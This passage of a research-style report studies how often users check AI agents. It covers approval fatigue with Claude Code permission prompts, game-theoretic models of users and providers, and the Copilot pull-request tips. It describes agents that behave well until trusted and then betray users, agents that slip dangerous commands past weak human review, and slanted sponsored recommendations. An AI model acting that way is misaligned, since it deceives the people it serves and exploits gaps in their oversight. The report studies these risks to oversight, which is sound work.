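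Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

The model's trusting cooperator never stops checking altogether. But someone who clicks "don't ask again" stops checking those commands before they run, whatever the agent does later. She may still read the results, but by then the agent may have deleted a file she can't recover.

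### Checking in everyday chatbot use

Estimates of how often people check ordinary chatbots vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. But in *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it.

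People may remember checking more carefully than they did. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users engaged most with the sources their chatbot gave them, but they hovered over sources only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Users of chatbots with less accurate references also checked little and were mostly satisfied. They may have checked elsewhere, but these results don't suggest that people checked more where the agent was less reliable.

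Pyae also tested whether people who trust chatbots check them less. He found a correlation of 0.01, which is practically none, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17. After he excluded five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, so a weak link is still possible. He measured trust and checking with one statement each, and most of his participants were young people in technical fields. More of them said they always verified facts (68%) than creative ideas (37%).

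This result is consistent with the model, which treats trust as behaviour. But it suggests that a provider can't learn how often users check its chatbot by asking how much they trust it.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded people's behaviour and got a different result from Pyae's. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to log the web pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the properties of the answer. Some people checked every time, and others never did. The results may differ because this study used logs instead of memory, or because its participants were different.

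Neither study followed people as an agent's record grew. Pyae surveyed each person once, and six questions are too few to earn much trust. The attitudes that Yazan and colleagues measured may come from years of good or bad experience with other chatbots, or just from temperament.

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked about bad experiences in a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where chatbots often lack information about local conditions. Of those who reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. A worse record is therefore associated with more checking, as the model predicts. But people who check more also find more errors, so the checking may have come first.

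People who expect an AI system to save them more time also seem more willing to accept output that nobody has checked. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a system for reviewing research literature, found a modest correlation of 0.30 between the two. No participant had completed a full review with the system, so the researchers think the answers partly reflect a general liking for AI.

Among these studies of people, only the Trust Game experiment both varied the price of a check and followed the same people as a record grew, and its results support the model. The evidence from real use is also consistent with the model, but much of it would look the same if people just got tired of checking.

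### How much a quick approval catches

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the best available evidence on how well users check agents' actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they understood to be about coding. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

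The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier in auto mode, which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from the published counts.) Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

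Testers did worse as sessions got longer. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Fatigue may be only part of the explanation. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has also seen the agent build a good record, and she may be relying on it. She has to answer every prompt, so she can't check less often and instead puts less effort into each check. A count of her clicks would still suggest that she had checked every command.

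In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. But the 13.6% figure shows that people also approve most commands they should refuse.

Users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans probably get more attention because they describe the work as a whole, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. But many of the rejected plans may be sound, and the developer may simply prefer a different design or have thought of something to add. Nobody tested users by planting bad plans among the good ones, so the 39% shows that users read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

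The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't risking their own work, and people may take more care with their own projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100% on catching dangerous commands.

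These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful, but they would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if people rejected dangerous commands three times as often on their own projects, they would still approve about 59% of them.

### What weak checks do to the model

The model's case for checking less depends on the checks working. The figures below are illustrative calculations that combine the testers' results with the model's default settings.

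Suppose a user checks a trusted agent in a quarter of rounds, and each check has a 13.6% chance of revealing a betrayal. Her chance of catching a betrayal in any given round is then 0.25 × 0.136, or about 3%. A betrayer can expect to exploit her for about 24 of the remaining 47 rounds, compared with 4 if her checks were perfect. If her checks catch only 5% of betrayals, as the testers' did late in a session, it can expect to exploit her for about 36 rounds.

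Checking more often would not solve the problem if the checks were no better. Even if she checked every round, she would need about 7 rounds on average to catch the betrayer. Someone whose checks always worked would catch it sooner, even if they checked only one round in four.

Weak checks also make the agent's good record less informative. An agent that cheats every time can never earn a user's trust if her checks are perfect. But if each check catches cheating only 13.6% of the time, the agent has about a 64% chance (0.864³) of passing the three checks that, in the model, establish trust. The user would need 21 clean checks in a row before that record was 20 times as likely with an honest agent as with one that always cheats, and her attention might be fading by then.

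This arithmetic may underestimate people who check rarely but carefully. A check in the model takes effort, while clicking "approve" takes a second or two. Someone who examines one command in four may catch a much larger share of the dangerous ones she sees. To stop as many overall as the testers did, she would have to recognise 54% of those she examined (0.136 ÷ 0.25), but only 20% to match the testers late in a session. The experienced users who let Claude run and then interrupt it may have replaced many poor checks with fewer but better ones, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show whether they did.

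### A field experiment on real projects

Perret and colleagues propose experiments in which people can pay to verify an AI agent's advice, such as a shopping chatbot's. The experiments would test whether the results of the Trust Game also apply to AI. Researchers would need to follow people working on their own projects for months to learn how their checking changes in real work.

Suppose about 1,750 developers agreed to use a coding agent for their normal work for three months, knowing that researchers would insert some test commands. Half would have to approve every command, and the others would see a random quarter of them. Within each half, the researchers would plant several agent mistakes in the first month for some developers to see, and would later undo them. The rest would see no planted mistakes.

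In the third month, each developer's agent would propose one dangerous command at a random moment. The software would block the command even if the developer approved it. For developers who were shown only a quarter of commands, a dangerous command they weren't shown would count as a miss. The researchers would also record how long developers looked at each prompt and whether they opened the affected files. With about 435 developers in each of the four groups, the experiment could distinguish a group that stopped 10% of the dangerous commands from one that stopped 5%. An outside organisation should run the experiment because the provider has an interest in the result.

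If people adjust their checking to an agent's record, then in the third month those who saw early mistakes should still look longer at each approval prompt and stop more dangerous commands than those who saw a clean record. If they just get tired, the record should make little difference, and people who must approve every command should do worse as the prompts add up. Checking fewer commands would be the better policy if the developers who saw a quarter of them stopped at least as many dangerous ones in total as those who saw them all.

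Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can run it and see whether it works. Someone who asks an agent about her pension may need as much expertise to check the answer as to work it out herself.

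## Do users' checks keep providers honest?

One customer's rare or careless checks may do little to protect her. But a provider has many customers, and if enough of them check and leave when they catch it cheating, cheating may become unprofitable. A customer who never checks would then get honest advice because others do.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled this process in *Trust or Check?*. Unlike the earlier models of trust, theirs puts users and providers in separate populations.

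### Five kinds of user and two kinds of provider

Each provider offers either a safe agent or an unsafe one. "Safe" in the model means that the agent complies with safety rules. For a sales agent, it could mean recommending what suits the customer. Users and providers meet in pairs for ten rounds, and each user follows one of five strategies:

- Some always use the agent and never check it.
- Some never use it.
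- A Tit-for-Tat user tries the agent and checks it every round. She uses it again only if it was safe last time.
- A truster begins like this, then checks only about one round in four after three safe rounds in a row, much as in the earlier models. Here, though, a provider that loses her trust can win it back.
- A distruster is the mirror image. After three unsafe rounds in a row, she stops using the agent and checks about one round in four to see whether it has improved.

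A user gains 4 points in each round she uses a safe agent and, in the default version, loses 0.8 in each round she uses an unsafe one. The provider earns 4 points in each round that someone uses its agent. A provider that makes its agent safe loses 0.5 points a round, even if nobody uses it. A provider that makes its agent unsafe avoids that loss, but an institution such as a regulator fines it for each round of use. As before, each check takes ε points from the user.

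### How few checkers are enough

The following calculation uses the paper's values but does not appear in the paper. If every user at least tries the agent, a safe provider earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round from each user.

With a fine of 0.1, an unsafe provider earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first bad round, so the provider earns 3.9 from her once, or 0.39 a round on average over ten rounds. If a share x of users never check, the unsafe provider's average is

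3.9x + 0.39(1 − x).

This is more than 3.5 only if x is above about 89%. So if 12 users in 100 check, they keep the provider honest towards the other 88.

A small share of users who check is enough in this example because safety costs the provider little. If it cost 2 points a round, half the provider's revenue, more than 54% of users would have to check. Longer relationships hardly help, since at the original cost even endless rounds would raise the maximum share of users who never check only from 89% to 90%.

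A larger fine can make safety more profitable for the provider even if nobody checks. With a fine of 1, an unsafe provider earns at most 3 a round, while a safe one earns 3.5. Any fine above the cost of safety has this effect, as long as most people use the agent.

### Letting others do the checking

The trouble is that nobody in the model has much reason to be one of the twelve. These are a user's average payoffs per round when a check costs 0.5:

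| User's strategy | With a safe agent | With an unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses, never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Truster | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Distruster | 3.50 | −0.32 |
| Never uses | 0 | 0 |

When the agent is safe, users who never check it do best. If the twelve checkers are all trusters, they lose about 2.9 points a round in total by checking. If they stopped, the provider would gain by becoming unsafe, and the other 88 users would each lose 4.8 points a round, or about 420 in total. But each truster would gain 0.24 points a round by leaving the checking to the other eleven.

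Checking is a public good here because it also benefits users who don't check, so people tend to do too little of it. Economists call this a free-rider problem. In the model, users who don't check do better while agents are safe, and others copy them, so checking gradually disappears.

### Three places to end up

Bashir and colleagues first let 100 users and 100 providers copy one another, using the imitation rule from Han and colleagues' model. Trusters and distrusters were the most common users when a check cost up to about 0.2. Including these two strategies increased use of the agent at every checking cost the researchers tried, though use fell as that cost rose.

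They also analysed populations so large that luck plays no part. There, a strategy with share x grows at the rate x × (its payoff − the average payoff). The researchers highlight three outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses the agents, and all of them are unsafe. This is stable if an unsafe agent is worse than no agent.
- Everyone uses unsafe agents. This is stable if an unsafe agent is still better than none and the fine is below the cost of safety.
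- Everyone uses safe agents. This is stable if the fine is above the cost of safety.

Users don't check in any of the three. The paper concludes that the good outcome requires both a sufficient fine and users who can afford to check occasionally, but its stability conditions support only the first requirement. Once everyone uses safe agents, a fine larger than the cost of safety keeps the agents safe, regardless of how much a check costs.

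Checks can still make safety more profitable when few people use the agent. Suppose the fine is 1 but only 30% of users use the agent. If none of them check, an unsafe provider averages 0.9 points per user in the population and a safe one 0.7, because the safe provider pays for safety even when people don't use the agent. If all of them check, the unsafe provider earns only 0.09, so being safe is more profitable.

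The second outcome fits the sales agent best. A shopper whose agent steers her to an overpriced kettle may still be better off than with no recommendation, because the kettle works. In the model, she has no reason to check the agent, because her only response to a bad result is to stop using it, and that would leave her worse off. Bashir and colleagues reran their simulations with an unsafe agent worth 0.8 to its user instead of −0.8. Most users then used the agents anyway, and only a strong fine made providers choose safety.

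### When checks get expensive

With a fine of 0.1, the result depends heavily on how much a check reduces the user's payoff. When the researchers started large populations with equal numbers of every strategy and made that reduction very small, distrusters became the most common users and all providers soon offered safe agents.

At a cost of 0.5, the populations went round in circles. The payoffs suggest why. While agents are safe, users who never check do best and spread. When they pass about 89% of users, unsafe provision pays and providers switch to it. Checking becomes worthwhile again only after many agents are already unsafe, at which point checkers spread and providers return to safety. (The paper instead links the cycles to a mixed state that, by its own conditions, exists only if the fine is at least as large as the cost of safety. Here the fine was a fifth of that cost.)

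At a cost of 1, users who never checked took over at first. Providers exploited them, people stopped using the agents, and nearly all providers stayed unsafe. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows how little room that cost leaves for checking.

| Cost of a check | Checking is a user's best choice if this share of providers is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% to 97% |
| 0.5 | 51% to 92% |
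| 1 | 80% to 84% |

Users do better to trust blindly below each range and to stay away above it. At a cost of 0.1, checking is worthwhile even when only a few providers are unsafe, but at a cost of 1, users have almost no reason to check until most providers are unsafe.

Users kept checking at higher costs in a third set of simulations, in which users and providers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Each player estimated what every strategy earned and, after using one, moved the estimate for that strategy 5% of the way towards the latest payoff. It then chose the strategy with the highest estimate, except 1% of the time, when it picked one at random.

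In these simulations, most providers stayed safe even when each check reduced the user's payoff by 1, because some trusters remained. When the reduction was 1.5, trusters became rarer and more providers turned unsafe. At 2, the checkers disappeared and almost all providers ended up offering unsafe agents that nobody used. But when players chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of providers were still safe at a reduction of 2. When players learned faster, safety collapsed at a smaller reduction.

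The random choices may explain much of this resilience. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so a user who picks at random 10% of the time becomes a checker at least 6% of the time, however burdensome checking is. That provides about half of the 11% needed to keep providers honest. Real populations also include people who check for reasons outside the model, such as curious hobbyists, researchers, and journalists who check as part of their job.

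### Where the model is too hopeful and where it is too gloomy

A provider in the model is always safe or always unsafe, so a truster finds out which in the first round and never trusts an unsafe one. Perret and colleagues had included a betrayer that behaves well until it wins trust. If a provider is safe for the first three of ten rounds and unsafe for the rest, with a fine of 0.1, its average payoff per round is 3.78 from users who never check and about 2.40 from trusters. The provider then gains from betrayal if more than about 80% of users never check, instead of 89%, so nearly twice as many users have to check to deter it.

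The assumption that a check always reveals the truth also overstates users' power. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users' checks were that weak, about 24% of users would have to check every round to make an always-unsafe provider unprofitable, even if they left for good as soon as they noticed unsafe behavior. If the checkers were trusters, who check less often after three rounds that look safe, the figure would be about 31%.

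Perhaps a more serious limitation is that the provider in the model treats all its customers alike. A provider that can see in its logs who checks could give those customers good advice and the rest slanted advice. It would then earn 3.5 a round from those who check and 3.9 from those who don't, which beats honesty however many people check. Checking would then protect only the customers who do it.

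The model's fines do not depend on what users find or report. If a regulator learns of bad conduct mainly from complaints, this assumption makes large fines look too effective, because once users stop checking, complaints will stop and the regulator will rarely impose fines. But a complaint could also have a much larger effect than it does in the model, if it led the regulator to fine a provider for its treatment of every customer.

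Regulators may not act even when they have the evidence. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an earlier model, treats regulators as a third population with their own costs and rewards. In the model, regulators need an incentive to regulate well. Users can create one by trusting agents only where regulators are effective, as long as regulation is not too expensive.

Other simplifications make users look weaker than they are. Users in the model never talk to one another, so each has to discover an unsafe agent herself. If one user's discovery reached everybody, a handful of checkers might be enough. Users in the model also have no other provider to go to. With checks at 0.5, a user who stayed with the unsafe agent worth 0.8 a round could instead average 3.18 by moving to a safe rival after one bad round, so she would have a strong reason to check after all.

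### Features that providers withdrew

Users have sometimes changed a provider's conduct very quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering model in April 2025. A case from March 2026 is closer to the shopper's problem. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, offers an AI assistant called Copilot. A colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked it to correct a typo in a pull request, which is a proposed change that other developers review. Copilot fixed the typo and added a line recommending Raycast, a productivity tool.

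Manson published a screenshot on 30 March. According to heise's *Advertisement or tip?*, a search found the same line in about 11,000 pull requests, and the news site Neowin found similar tips for various products in 1.5 million. GitHub switched the tips off the same day. A member of the Copilot team called them "the wrong judgement call" and promised not to do it again. Raycast had apparently not paid for the mention. GitHub later blamed a programming error instead and denied that the tips were advertisements, in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026).

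Checking worked well as a public good here, because one person's complaint stopped the tips for everyone. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The text was in plain view, colleagues review pull requests anyway, and anyone could search the public ones for the same words. That search proved that the odd sentence one person had noticed was part of a general practice. A shopper who suspects her chatbot of favouring a brand can't search other people's conversations to find out whether it does the same to them.

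GitHub gave way to users again that summer. From 20 July, turning on a tool called Code Quality also made Copilot review every proposed change automatically. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) announced that it had undone this because users had said adding a reviewer should be their choice. Here too, users could easily see the change.

In December 2025, OpenAI said it had turned off a ChatGPT feature that suggested other companies' apps during conversations, after users complained that the suggestions looked like ads. The head of ChatGPT denied that they were ads, but the company's chief research officer admitted that OpenAI "fell short", as TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) reports.

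### Complaints that changed less

Two months later, OpenAI began testing real, labeled ads. By August 2026, users of the paid Go plan were complaining about ads in their conversations, and at least one had responded by trying a rival for the first time. These complaints appear in The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026), a blog post that collects comments from online forums, so it can't show how common the reaction was.

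A larger sample confirms that people dislike the ads. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of six chatbots. Software rated 91% of the reviews about advertising as negative, compared with 83% of those about unreliable servers and 73% of those about subscription prices. Its ratings matched those of human readers about three-quarters of the time. The complaints in December may have encouraged OpenAI to label its ads clearly at first, but it has kept them.

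The most visible user revolt so far was over a government contract. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models in classified systems, shortly after the department's talks with Anthropic had broken down. The next day, US users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). New downloads fell by an estimated 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday, while Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app store.

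By 3 March, Sam Altman was saying that OpenAI would amend its contract with the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The Hans India's *OpenAI Revises Pentagon AI Deal After Backlash and ChatGPT Uninstall Surge* reports that the revised version rules out mass surveillance of Americans and requires a further contract change before intelligence agencies can use the models.

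The timing suggests that the backlash helped bring about the new terms, though critics in the press and among OpenAI's own staff may have mattered as much. The episode is weak evidence for the model in any case, because people learned of the deal from OpenAI's announcement, not by checking ChatGPT's answers. Users also cannot check whether the Pentagon keeps to the new terms.

OpenAI may also have lost few users. A fourfold rise in deletions could still be a small number, depending on how many there are on a normal day. *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (KTVU, 2026) reports that QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claimed 2.5 million participants, including people who had only shared the news. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The sociologist Dana Fisher, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's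 *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, said that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but a large one can put pressure on it. OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved one of OpenAI's products for unclassified work at the end of August.

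Users have even less influence over providers when they can't prove what they suspect. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) describes a recurring complaint that chatbots have quietly got worse over a few months. Providers can change a model without notice, and users seldom save earlier questions and answers to compare it with. Some users may instead have come to expect more.

All these cases reached the news because somebody noticed a problem. When no customer spots a slanted recommendation, nobody reports it, so the known cases probably make users' checks look more effective than they are.

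### Customers who leave for other reasons

Disappointed customers are a greater threat to a provider when they can easily switch to another, and many can. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a mostly tech-savvy sample, found that only 17.6% of respondents used a single chatbot. A working paper based on US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI estimates that these companies keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

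However, CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank saw little switching in its data and found AI subscriptions "getting stickier". This finding and the earlier one could both be true if customers now stay longer than they used to but most still leave within a year.

However, switching in the card data rose around major model releases, which suggests that many customers were following better products, although the records don't show why customers stopped paying. Such switching rewards providers for capability, but it rewards honesty only if customers can tell which providers are honest.

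Many people also keep paying when they might not want to. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) found that customers of ten subscription services were much more likely to cancel in months when their bank replaced their card, which forced them to decide whether to renew. They estimate that inattention raises sellers' revenues by 14% to more than 200%, compared with what fully attentive customers would pay. If people overlook a charge on their card statement, a provider need not expect them to notice a slanted recommendation and leave over it.

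### Data that would settle the question

The card payment records run until April 2026, so researchers could use them to count how many paying customers left OpenAI in the weeks after the Pentagon deal, how many went to Anthropic and how many came back. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) does something similar with opinions. It links reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version available when people wrote them, so researchers can see whether ratings fall after an update. Such studies are still rare.

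Neither source would show whether providers behave better because users check. To find out, researchers need to make checking easier for some providers' customers and not for others', then compare how the providers behave.

Suppose 200 online shops use AI sales agents. A consumer organisation releases a free browser tool that displays cheaper products of the same quality beside an agent's recommendation, but it works on only 100 of the shops, chosen at random. For a few months before the release and a year after, auditors send artificial shoppers with known needs to all 200 shops. They record how often each agent recommends a sponsored product over one that suits the shopper better. If a shop's agent does this in 10% of its recommendations, the auditors could measure that rate to within about six percentage points with 100 visits.

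The auditors should give the tool to only some of the artificial shoppers. If checks are a public good, the shops that the tool covers should give better advice to both groups once enough real customers use it. If the shops can tell who is checking, only shoppers with the tool should benefit. The auditors should also record how many real customers install the tool, because the model predicts little change until their number passes a threshold and a large one after that. They would also have to keep visiting after the advice improves, to see whether customers stop using the tool and the slanted recommendations come back.
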